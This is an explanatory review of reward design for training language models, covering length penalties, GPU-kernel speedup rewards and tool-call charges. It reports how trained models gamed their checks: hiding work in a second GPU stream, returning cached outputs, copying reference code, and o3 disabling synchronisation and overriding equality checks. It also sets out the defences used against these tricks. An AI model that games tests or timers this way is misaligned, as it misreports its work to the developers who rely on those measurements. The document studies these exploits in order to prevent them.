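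They dispute Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO, arguing that a longer response also contributes more tokens to the sum, so its total weight is still −1. This is true, but each token still gets less weight. They instead argue that a negative advantage makes every sampled token less likely, including the one that ends the response, so the model becomes more likely to continue. If so, Dr. GRPO would not remove this part of the pressure toward longer responses, because this part does not depend on averaging over response length.

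Researchers also dispute how much the averaging matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect under GRPO because the effects of correct and wrong answers roughly cancel. Suppose a group has one correct and one wrong answer at 1,000 tokens, and one of each at 4,000. At each length, the update encourages the correct answer as strongly as it discourages the wrong one. Average length may then barely change, even as correct answers get shorter and wrong ones get longer.

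Small-scale measurements partly fit this account. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, on 100 grade-school problems, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a related fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and wrong answers than when trained on correct answers alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without becoming more accurate.

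If the model always gets a question wrong, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so the averaging cannot lengthen its answers. When Fatemi and colleagues tried GRPO on four such problems, outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to the penalty for departing from the original model, the only remaining signal.

Their remedy for long outputs is a second phase of PPO on problems that the model sometimes solves. Training on only eight such problems cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average length from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of a large gain on multiple-choice science questions; average accuracy on the three mathematics tests fell from 62.4% to 60.1%.

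Growth of this kind comes from a flaw in how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. Fatemi and colleagues argue that it is not reward hacking. It isn't gaming in the sense used here either, since a long wrong answer earns no more reward than a short one.

### When a penalty on length backfires

The short reward in He et al. affected each model differently. The 4-billion-parameter model at first used fewer tokens and stayed accurate. Its responses later grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer, even as correct ones kept getting shorter. Fewer responses reached a final answer, but those that did were about as accurate as before. The 8-billion-parameter model's responses rebounded only modestly, and the smallest model's collapsed in length after about 35 steps. The evidence that a length penalty can lengthen outputs therefore comes mostly from the 4-billion-parameter run.

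The rebound looks like failed training, because the model was losing reward by rambling. Under the short reward, a wrong answer gets −0.16 at 1,000 tokens and −1 at the limit.

He and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that continued pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so it produced invalid or incoherent text on more and more questions. The averaging may also have contributed, since the GRPO loss printed in their paper includes it. At the same advantage, each token in a 6,144-token failure gets about a third of the weight of a token in a 2,000-token one. Repeating the run with a constant divisor would help separate the two explanations.

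Their fix, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), chooses between rewarding and penalizing length separately for each question. It sorts the 16 rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

$$r = y + d \cdot \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $d$ is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. When every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, the halves tie and the length term disappears. This removes the pressure from the groups where GRPO's division would otherwise give it full strength.

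The table shows average accuracy and tokens on AIME 2025, AIME 2026, HMMT 2026 (another mathematics competition) and MATH-500.

| Model | Original | GRPO, correctness only | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1% / 11,586 | 41.2% / 9,049 | 43.8% / 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7% / 11,078 | 54.8% / 7,767 | 57.4% / 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% / 11,200 | 58.6% / 8,371 | 59.6% / 7,707 |

CARE's headline token saving of 37% is relative to the original 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO already saved 30%, and CARE used only 8–11% fewer tokens than GRPO across the three models. Its accuracy advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. When the team repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, the average gain over GRPO was 1.7 points for the smallest model, 0.7 for the middle one and 0.6 for the largest.

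CARE can still reward filler. If only one of the 16 rollouts is correct and it falls in the longer half, the reward favours length for all 16, including the 15 wrong ones. The choice of sign is also noisy. He and colleagues recalculated it from eight randomly chosen rollouts, and when the full group's sign was nonzero, the two matched only about three-quarters of the time. Including ties raised the agreement to 93–95%, and they base their claim that the signal is stable on this higher figure.

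The method can correct itself, because padding that makes long answers less accurate will eventually flip the sign. It is unclear whether this prevents the repetition seen under the long reward. The paper reports no repetition measure for CARE and does not compare its final results with the two plain length rewards.

### Rewards that grade only the answer

A reward model, a separate model trained to score responses, may give higher scores to longer text. If it is given only the final answer, the model in training can raise its score by lengthening the answer but gains little by lengthening its thinking. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, found this when training Qwen3-8B-Base at Tencent on a mixture of mathematics, science and everyday requests. Answers to the everyday requests grew rapidly, while the thinking stayed about the same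 length.

They responded with two penalties. One starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reaches −1 when it is 2,048 tokens longer. The other applies to answers longer than 1,024 tokens. With both in place, thinking and answers grew longer together, and answers were shorter on average than without the penalties.

However, the first penalty also rewards empty thinking. A 2,000-token answer with no thinking loses 0.97 points, and adding 1,500 tokens of thinking removes that penalty whatever the tokens contain. Training doubles this term, so the padding raises the reward by 1.94 points. The reward model's own scores range from −5 to 5.

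That may be what happened when Zeng and colleagues kept the penalties but trained only on everyday requests. Thinking and answers both got much longer after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at around step 150. They describe the growth as reward hacking without substantive reasoning. The mixed training probably did better because only correct answers earned reward on mathematics and science problems, and empty thinking does not produce correct answers.

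### Judging the text instead of counting it

A penalty for repeated token sequences, like the one Yeo and colleagues used, takes little compute and acts directly on the filler. But it can miss calculations that the model redoes in different words and digressions that never repeat.

*CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to edit each correct rollout, only by deleting text. The editor removes repeated reasoning, illegible or irrelevant passages, and anything unnecessary after the solution. If the edited version still has the correct answer, training reinforces it in place of the original. In one example, a model found the right answer and then ran a Python check that failed because of rounding. It spent most of the remaining response trying to fix the check. The editor cut the text from 3,566 characters to 1,348.

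Wu and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more repetitive than before training, although the reward did not depend on length. Adding CLORE reduced repetition, text after the answer, and passages that three commercial models rated illegible.

Token use clearly falls, but the effect on accuracy is mixed. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, weighting each test equally. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, used here with a penalty for approaching the token limit.

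| Training method | Without CLORE | With CLORE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.2% / 3,081 | 52.3% / 2,460 |
| DAPO | 53.0% / 2,461 | 51.3% / 1,966 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 51.7% / 2,816 | 51.6% / 2,640 |
| ThinkPrune | 50.3% / 2,723 | 52.1% / 2,302 |

DAPO without any editing produced outputs as short as those from GRPO with CLORE and was slightly more accurate. On this model, judging content balanced accuracy and length no better than a good method based on length alone. The evidence for judging content is stronger on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where adding CLORE to GRPO raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 45.7% and cut length from 963 tokens to 597.

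The paper explains CLORE inconsistently. It describes a second loss term as teaching the model to prefer the edited version, but the printed formula favours the original. An appendix says instead that the term keeps the model close to its own writing. The experiments fit the appendix better, since removing the term shortened responses the most and lowered accuracy on most tests. The shortening therefore seems to come from reinforcing the edited text.

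Running the editor requires an extra GPU and made each training step 33–65% slower for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although shorter rollouts offset part of the slowdown. Wu and colleagues edit only correct rollouts, because these need fewer changes and so stay closer to what the model would write itself. Long wrong answers therefore go unedited, even though GRPO's averaging penalizes them less per token and they grew in He and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter run.

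## Code that only appears to run faster

The penalties described so far apply to a model's own tokens. A developer who wants a model to write fast software instead penalizes the running time of the program the model writes. That program runs on the same machine as the timer, often in the same process, so it can change what the timer records. Most documented cases of this come from training models to write GPU kernels.

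### Kernels and the speedup reward

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and performs one step of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, comes with kernels for standard operations. An engineer can often make the code faster by *fusing* several operations into one kernel, which avoids moving intermediate results in and out of memory. Writing fused kernels takes considerable expertise, so developers would like models to do it.

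Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) created KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs for a model to speed up: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete AI models (Level 3). According to Scaling Intelligence Lab's introduction to the test, *KernelBench*, the grader runs the original and new programs on random inputs, checks that their outputs match, and compares their running times.

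The same measurements can serve as a reward, which pays the speedup ratio described earlier only if the outputs match:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{outputs match}] \cdot \frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

If the original program takes 10 milliseconds ($T_{\text{ref}}$), a correct program that takes 5 milliseconds gets a reward of 2, and a wrong one gets no reward. A correct program that makes the timer record 0.1 milliseconds gets a reward of 100.

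### How CUDA-L1's programs avoided the timer

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, with this reward on the KernelBench tasks. It used GRPO and added earlier programs for the same task to each prompt, along with their measured speedups, favouring fast programs in the selection. A program with a false speedup could therefore influence the model both through the training update and as an example in later prompts.

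In the initial version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited the timer, which produced a false overall speedup of 18 times. If that figure is the average over all tasks, and the other 168 programs averaged between one and three times the original speed, the 82 must have averaged around 50 times.

A GPU takes its work from queues called *streams*, which can run in parallel. The main processor adds operations to a stream and carries on without waiting for the GPU to finish them. KernelBench placed a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them. The generated programs put their calculations in a second stream. This left almost nothing between the markers, so the GPU reached the end marker while the calculations were still running.

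The correctness test could not catch this because the outputs were right. The grader recorded the end time and then waited for the whole GPU to finish, so the results were complete when it compared them.

GitHub users found another way to move work outside the timed period. A program could return an object that stored only its inputs, then do the calculation when the grader compared the object with the reference output. Li and colleagues now require the program's output to be an ordinary block of data with memory already allocated.

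The model also learned to write programs that did less work instead of hiding it. They reduced settings that the KernelBench task specifies, such as the batch size (the number of inputs to process at once). The paper's description of this exploit does not explain how these programs passed the comparison of outputs.

Other programs stored an output together with the memory address of its input. When a new input arrived at the same address, they returned the old output without calculating anything. Different inputs normally give different outputs, but a few stored results passed because the grader accepts any output that is close enough to the reference at every position.

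Weaknesses in the tasks help explain how this could happen. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the tasks and removed 43 for faults such as outputs that barely varied. One example was the average of a softmax, an operation that turns $n$ numbers into shares adding up to 1. That average is always $1/n$, so a stored answer is right for every input. Li and colleagues tested each program on 1,000 random inputs, compared with five in earlier work, but extra inputs cannot expose a stored answer if the correct answer never changes.

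### How strong the defences were

Li and colleagues changed the timer so that the main stream waits for the program's other streams before it records the end time. However, the published code waits only for streams on a list, so work on any other stream would still go untimed. Waiting for the whole GPU to finish would make the list unnecessary.

They also measured each program for up to 30 minutes on a GPU that nothing else was using. If the measured speed was more than three times the original, they repeated the measurement on a second GPU, and the second result had to be within 10% of the first. This protects against random timing errors, but a program that hides its work in a second stream should get the same false result on both GPUs.

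To catch exploits that the timer missed, DeepReinforce used DeepSeek-R1 to read the code whenever the reward jumped. It also gave the model the three most similar cases from a database of more than 500 known exploit patterns. DeepReinforce's own post, *CUDA-L1* (2025), reports a detection accuracy of over 60% and says that using the database improved accuracy by 25%.

A checker that catches 60% of exploits and gives them zero reward would be too weak to deter them when the reward has no upper limit. If the reward equals the reported speedup, an exploit that reports a speedup of 50 times would still earn 20 on average, while a typical honest program earns about 1.4. Training would also favour the kinds of exploit that the checker tends to miss.

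The last defence was to clip the reward:

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\, -1.5,\, 1.5\right)$$

Here $r$ is the measured speedup, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent rewards. Li and colleagues justify the value of 1.5 by saying that a 1.5x speedup is already significant, and DeepReinforce calls it the "maximum reasonable speedup" in its post. But the formula clips a normalized score, so the limit is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the speedup this corresponds to depends on recent rewards.

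This makes the clip weakest when exploits are common. Suppose that 90% of programs run 1.4 times as fast as the original and 10% use an exploit to appear 50 times as fast. The mean is then 6.3 and the standard deviation 14.6, so only speedups above about 28 times are clipped. If the exploits disappeared and the standard deviation fell to 0.4, speedups above 2 times would be clipped, including real ones.

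GRPO normalizes rewards after the clip is applied, which can cancel the clip's effect. In a group with one exploit and seven honest programs of equal speed, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 with or without the clip. Capping the speedup itself would not fix this within such a group, but it would make detection much more effective on average. With a cap of 3, an exploit that escapes the checker 40% of the time gets an average reward of 1.2, less than the typical honest program.

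### The published speedups and their revision

The first abstract of *CUDA-L1*, still on Hugging Face, reported an average speedup of 17.7 times and a maximum of 449 times. The average is close to the 18-times speedup that the later paper calls artificial, so the timer exploit probably inflated the original average.

A commenter on the same page said that tests by several people had found severe timing errors. The grader did not wait properly for work in other streams, and it did not clear the GPU's cache between repeated runs. Some programs passed the correctness test with results stored during warm-up, then gave wrong results. Others contained no new kernel, or ran faster because of PyTorch settings that the original program could also have used. The commenter retested five randomly chosen problems with these faults corrected and found speedups below 1.5 times.

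The team replied that it had fixed the synchronization and added comparisons with stronger baselines. The revised *CUDA-L1* paper reports an average speedup of 3.12 times, a median of 1.42 and a maximum of 120, as does the version accepted at ICLR 2026. The new median is consistent with the commenter's small sample.

The average still depends heavily on a few tasks. In the task with the 120-fold speedup, the original program performs a three-dimensional convolution and several other operations, then limits the result in a way that always gives zero. The generated program skips the calculation and returns stored zeros. It is correct for every input and really is faster, but only because the task was badly designed. Leaving out this program would lower the average from 3.12 to about 2.65.

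A very large speedup can also be a real improvement, so developers cannot identify exploits by the size of the speedup alone. Another task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary one. The original program builds the diagonal matrix and performs the full multiplication. The model's version scales each row of the second matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry and runs 64 times as fast. It contains no custom kernel either, but it gives the right answer with far less work.

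### Kernels that never run

A model can also earn the reward for correct outputs without writing a useful kernel. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave each correct program a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, often copied the PyTorch original, sometimes inside code that first tried something else. A copy runs at the original speed and earns 1.3, while a correct new kernel that runs at half the speed earns 0.8.

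Baronio and colleagues say training reinforced the copying so strongly because, when the model cannot yet write working kernels, a copied program may be the only one in its group to receive any reward. With 16 rollouts, that program gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lucky guess on a hard mathematics problem. The team switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model and gave zero reward to any program that called PyTorch's standard operations.

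A rule that checks a program's text is easy to satisfy. AutoTriton, an earlier model trained to write kernels in the programming language Triton, received no reward unless its code contained the marker that declares a Triton kernel. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that it sometimes wrote a kernel but never called it. About 10% of its programs on Level 1 tasks exploited the grader. In one example of this kind of exploit, the program also skipped the real calculation when PyTorch was in its default training mode, which made it appear even faster.

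Liu and colleagues' check records every Triton kernel that the GPU launches when the program runs, tests the program in both training and evaluation mode, and marks it as incorrect if no Triton kernel runs. Without the check, their model stopped improving after about 50 steps. With it, the share of exploits on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3% during training of the 14-billion-parameter model.

The check requires a kernel to run, but the kernel need not do anything useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that call the original PyTorch operation and pass its result through a kernel that only copies it. Others run a kernel and ignore its output. Both kinds would pass the check, so the remaining 3% may be an underestimate.

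### Lazy optimization

Even a real kernel may barely improve performance. In one example of what Liu and colleagues call *lazy optimization*, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left the expensive operations to PyTorch. The program was correct and the timer was accurate, but the new kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU's running time. The paper also gives this share as 0.0014, or 0.14%, which is still negligible.

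The initial reward makes trivial changes a sensible strategy. A correct program earns 1 plus its speedup ratio, which is capped at 3. Suppose a trivial change always works and makes the program 2% faster, earning 2.02. A fusion that makes it 50% faster earns 2.5 if it is correct and nothing otherwise, so it has a higher expected reward only if it works more than 81% of the time. If the reward counted only the improvement over the original program, that threshold would be 4%.

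The table shows how many programs on Level 2 tasks were both correct and at least as fast as each threshold. The last two columns use a harder baseline, in which PyTorch's automatic compiler has already optimized the original program.

| Model | 1 times | 1.2 times | 1 times, compiled | 1.2 times, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6% | 9.2% | not reported | not reported |
| 8-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | not reported | not reported |
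| Dr. Kernel, 8 billion parameters | 46.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 0.8% |
| Dr. Kernel, 14 billion parameters | 49.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 22.1% | 3.6% |

AutoTriton's drop from 30.6% to 9.2% is a clear case of lazy optimization but weak evidence about speed rewards because, according to Liu and colleagues, its training rewarded only correctness. Their own early runs are more relevant because the reward included speed. In those runs, the share of programs that reached a 1× speedup kept rising, while the share that reached 1.2× levelled off after about 100 steps.

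They first suspected unstable training. Discarding rollouts for which the training software and the text-generating software disagreed about token probabilities made training steadier, but did not raise the limit. They then added a term for the share of the running time spent in the model's own kernels:

$$R = C \cdot \left(1 + \text{speedup} + \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

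Here $C$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, $T_{\text{generated}}$ is the time spent in the generated kernels, and $T_{\text{total}}$ is the program's total GPU running time. In the example above, if the fused kernel accounts for 86% of the running time, the ambitious program earns 3.36 and needs to be correct in only 60% of attempts.

They also filtered the training data by this share, discarding every rollout whose kernels took up less than 30% of the running time and keeping every one above 40%. Between those values, the chance of keeping a rollout rose steadily from zero to one.

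The new term appears to reward slow kernels, since a slower kernel takes up a larger share of the time. In most cases the speedup term prevents this. If the generated kernels take time $K$ and the rest of the program takes $O$, the last two terms add up to

$$\frac{T_{\text{ref}} + K}{O + K}$$

This falls as $K$ grows, provided the rest of the program takes less time than the whole original. The cap on the speedup creates an exception. Suppose the original takes 10 milliseconds and the new program takes 1, half of it in generated kernels. Its reward is 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. If those kernels took 2.8 milliseconds instead of 0.5, the speedup would still count as 3, and the reward would rise to 4.85. Liu and colleagues note that speedups above 3 times are uncommon, so the flaw probably matters little for current models of this size.

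Adding the new term and the filter substantially raised the share of programs that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the uncompiled original. For the 14-billion-parameter model, that share was 25.6%, but only 1.9% of its programs were at least 1.2 times as fast as the compiled original. This suggests that a developer could get most of the larger improvements by turning on the compiler.

*StitchCUDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model to score each program on the range of operations it improves and the quality of its engineering. The reward falls to zero if the program is flagged for a serious exploit. This can catch a trivial kernel that runs correctly, but it depends on the second model's judgement.

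### Similar exploits in tests

Models also exploit timers in tests where no training takes place. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast Triton kernel. Its program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer and returned it. The program also disabled the command that makes the grader wait for the GPU, so the timer recorded almost no time. In another case, o3 replaced the operation that tests whether two outputs are equal, so that every comparison succeeded.

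METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which contains AI research tasks. METR suggests that exploits were easier on RE-Bench because the model could see the entire scoring function, though harder tasks might also explain the difference. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes one of these tasks, in which the AI must speed up a training script while producing nearly the same trained model. Copying the trained model from the original run skips the training that the grader is timing.

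o3 received no reward in these runs, so they cannot show that a speed reward caused the behaviour. METR takes them as evidence that o3 learned to exploit graders in earlier training, which is plausible because the tests resemble training tasks. But o3 also exploited a programming contest that did not measure speed, so its exploits are not limited to timers.

Shetty and Jain (2025) audited GSO, a test in which models optimize real software and must achieve at least 95% of an expert's speedup. They used GPT-5 to compare each model's changes with the expert's several times and took the majority verdict. On average, about 30% of the models' solutions were exploits, and 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. For o3, the share of attempts that were passing exploits was as high as 30%. Some exploits stored earlier results or removed features, while others worked well only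 on the test cases.

Exploits became rarer as Shetty and Jain raised the speed requirement, because most of the tricks did not make code as fast as an expert's. Raising the requirement would have the opposite effect on CUDA-L1's second-stream exploit, which produced apparent speedups beyond anything a legitimate program could achieve. A high speed requirement helps against crude shortcuts and lazy optimization only if the timer is accurate.

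*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger count, broken down by type of exploit. The team ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems at Nvidia and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower numerical precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the grader's functions, such as the timer | 134 | 3.3% |
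| Hiding work in another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other types | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common exploit does make the program faster, by calculating with 16-bit numbers and converting the result to 32 bits. A generous error tolerance hides the loss of accuracy. Exploits that interfere with the timing, by replacing functions or using another stream, make up about 40% of the rejected submissions.

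The 2.5% for hidden streams is far below CUDA-L1's 32.8%, but the two figures measure different things. CUDA-L1's figure covers one program per task from a model trained against a faulty timer. Nvidia's covers every submission from agents whose exploits the grader was already checking for. We would expect this difference if training spread a successful exploit, but it does not prove that training did so.

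### Making the timer harder to exploit

Some defences remove the opportunity for an exploit. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to new memory addresses before each timed run, so a program cannot use the address to look up a stored answer. They clear the GPU's cache, reject unusual types of output, and check that the timing functions are still the originals. They also forbid all additional streams, which blocks the exploit that CUDA-L1 used but rules out some legitimate ways of running work in parallel.

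Their score also limits what an exploit can gain. They estimate the shortest time in which the hardware could do the calculation, $T_{\text{SOL}}$, and compare the new program's time with it:

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

where $T_b$ is the time of an already optimized baseline. Matching the baseline gives 0.5 and reaching the hardware limit gives 1. A faked time can therefore at most double the baseline's score, where the speedup ratio has no maximum. Lin and colleagues use this score for a benchmark, but it could also serve as a reward.

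A program that reports a time below the hardware limit needs inspection. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so no program that does them all can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. However, the check misses a false time of 0.2 milliseconds because it is above the limit, and it can flag a legitimate program that avoids most of the operations, as in the diagonal matrix task.

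The same lab also lengthened many KernelBench tasks that had finished in microseconds. At that scale, the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can exceed the time spent on the calculation. One simple operation went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. Longer runs make differences between programs easier to measure and the reward less noisy.

Layered checks have also reduced exploits in public competitions, where people and AI agents can see the grading code. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines fixed rules, hardware limits and a language model. The model looks for new exploits and turns its most confident findings into further rules. The share of submissions with exploits fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998). Some of the fall could be due to exploits the system missed, or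 to changes in who was competing.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework, with the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes that the kernel cannot modify. Hiding work in another stream should then gain little, because later steps in the framework have to wait for the result. But running a whole framework takes longer than timing one kernel, and a training run may need to repeat the measurement for thousands of rollouts.

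## Agents charged for tool calls and waiting time

An AI agent alternates between reasoning and calling outside tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Each call takes time and often costs money. Its result also stays in the agent's context, so the model processes it again at every later step. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GAIA, a test of research questions that require several tools. An agent built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 wrote about 1,900 tokens per question but processed 104,400, counting tokens again each time the model reread them. A length penalty on the model's own tokens would miss nearly all of this processing, so some developers penalize each call instead.

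### What agents do when calls are free

Many tool calls are unnecessary. Ye and colleagues had a judge model examine 221 attempts at GAIA questions by two Qwen3.5 models. It judged that 68% of the calls could be removed or merged without losing evidence needed for the answer. Some calls confirmed a fact the agent had already established, and others repeated an earlier search almost word for word.

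Training that rewards only correct answers can teach an agent to use tools by default. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.2% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems without tools before GRPO training. After GRPO training with tools, it solved 90.8% and made 1.08 tool calls per problem.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more extreme case with chemistry questions. Each question came with a reference list of the tool calls needed to answer it, 3.15 on average. One reward rose with the share of these calls that the model made with the right arguments, and did not penalize any other calls. After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them to a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes, it used up its budget without giving an answer.

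Calling nearly every tool was a good strategy for this reward because it matched 98% of the reference tools, and the reward didn't penalize extra calls. The reward also ignored the final answer, so the model lost no reward by never giving one.

The remedy was to score precision, the share of the model's calls that were on the list, as well as recall, the share of the list that the model called. The F1 score combines the two:

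$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a question needs three calls, a model that makes those three and 15 others has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.17, so its F1 score is 0.29 instead of 1. Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards of this kind. With each one, the model made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished, even though two of the three rewards still did not depend on the answer.

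A reward that penalizes only tool calls missing from a list of necessary ones gives the model no incentive to skip a necessary call. But most tasks have no such list, and a penalty on every call also applies to the necessary ones.

### Agents that stop using tools

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, introduced an early and widely copied charge for tool calls, called OTC. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls as the number of calls rises. In the version for PPO, an agent that makes $m$ calls gets the factor

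$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where a smaller constant $c$ makes the charge harsher. With $c$ at 4, the factor is 1 for no calls, 0.59 for three and 0.26 for ten. The GRPO version compares each rollout with the fewest calls that have produced a correct answer to the same question. Wang and colleagues report that OTC cut calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy.

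The same penalty can also teach an agent to answer from memory when it should look something up. Suppose that answers from memory are right 40% of the time, and that a beginner who makes three tool calls is right 45% of the time. With the factor above, the average reward is 0.40 for answering from memory and 0.26 for using tools. A practised agent that is right 80% of the time with three calls would average 0.47, so it would do better with tools than from memory. But if the penalty applies from the start, the beginner may give up tools, as the wolf gave up hunting, before it becomes practised.

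Chen and colleagues make this argument against OTC but do not include OTC in their experiments. When they varied the strength of the penalty in their own method, a moderate penalty improved accuracy and a very large one reduced it. The strength made little difference in the first 25 steps or so, but their method weakens the penalty while the model is still inaccurate, so this does not test a strong early penalty.

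Ye and colleagues observed tool avoidance. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with their own implementation of OTC. After step 300, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 0.01 tool calls per rollout. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks fell.

This model had used tools for hundreds of steps, which does not fit the explanation that a beginner never learns to use them. A more likely cause is that the standard for efficiency, the fewest calls in any correct rollout, drops as the agent makes fewer calls. One lucky answer from memory lowers it to zero. Once every rollout in a group makes no calls, GRPO has no example of tool use to reinforce, as with the hybrid models that settled on one mode.

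The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did not collapse in this way. They also trained at a lower learning rate, so their size may not be the reason.

Even without a collapse, OTC could remove calls that the agent needed. The 4-billion-parameter model halved its calls on GAIA, from 8.27 to 4.14, and its success rate stayed at about 28%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 and its success rate from 45.2% to 30.6%. Its success rate also fell by 6 to 14 points on three similar tests. A test on GAIA alone would have missed this loss because GAIA attempts contain so many wasted calls.

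OTC does not always do harm. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims with tools that extract information from charts and other images. Adding OTC's efficiency term cut tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two tests.

### Charging less on hard questions

Chen and colleagues' method, EAPO, tries to find out whether a question needs tools at all. For each question, it generates 16 rollouts and disables the tools in at least two of them. It then multiplies the reward by

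$$d + (1 - d)\, e^{-\beta(c - c_{\min})}$$

where $d$ is the share of rollouts that failed, $c$ is the number of calls, $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct rollout, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. With $\beta$ at 1, a correct rollout with one extra call keeps 45% of its reward if 14 of the 16 rollouts were correct, and 92% if only two were. The charge is therefore weak on hard questions, and also early in training, when most questions are hard for the model.

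Averaged over nine tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.2 with EAPO and 54.2 with plain GRPO, and it made 18% fewer tool calls with EAPO. All of the reduction came from questions that require searching for facts. Calls rose slightly on mathematics questions. The model still made about one call per grade-school problem, so it had not learned to avoid tools where it needed them least.

*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) had more success with these problems. It penalizes tool calls only in correct rollouts, and only on questions the model solves more than 20% of the time. Calls on GSM8K fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the harder AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%.

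Testing the model with its tools disabled helps show whether it needs fewer tool calls or is just avoiding them. In this test, it beat the ordinary GRPO model by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so it had become better at solving problems without tools.

Fang and Sun also keep GRPO's division from magnifying the penalty. They compute separate advantages for correctness and efficiency, and limit the second to slightly less than the first plus a small constant. In a mixed group, this keeps a correct rollout's advantage positive if the constant is small enough. In an all-correct group, the correctness advantage is zero, so a rollout with many calls can still get a small negative advantage.

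### Comparing each success with the cheapest one

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, trained agents for long web searches, which can take dozens of calls. Their reward multiplies three scores, for correctness, tool use and length. A wrong answer scores zero whatever it cost. A correct one receives the tool score

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \frac{2e^{-\delta}}{e^{-\delta} + 1}, \qquad \delta = \frac{C - C_{\min}}{C_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

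where $C$ is the number of calls, $C_{\min}$ is the number in the cheapest correct rollout for the same question, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. If the cheapest success took five calls, one with six calls scores 0.90 and one with ten scores 0.54. The length score has the same form, so the agent cannot save calls for free by writing much longer reasoning.

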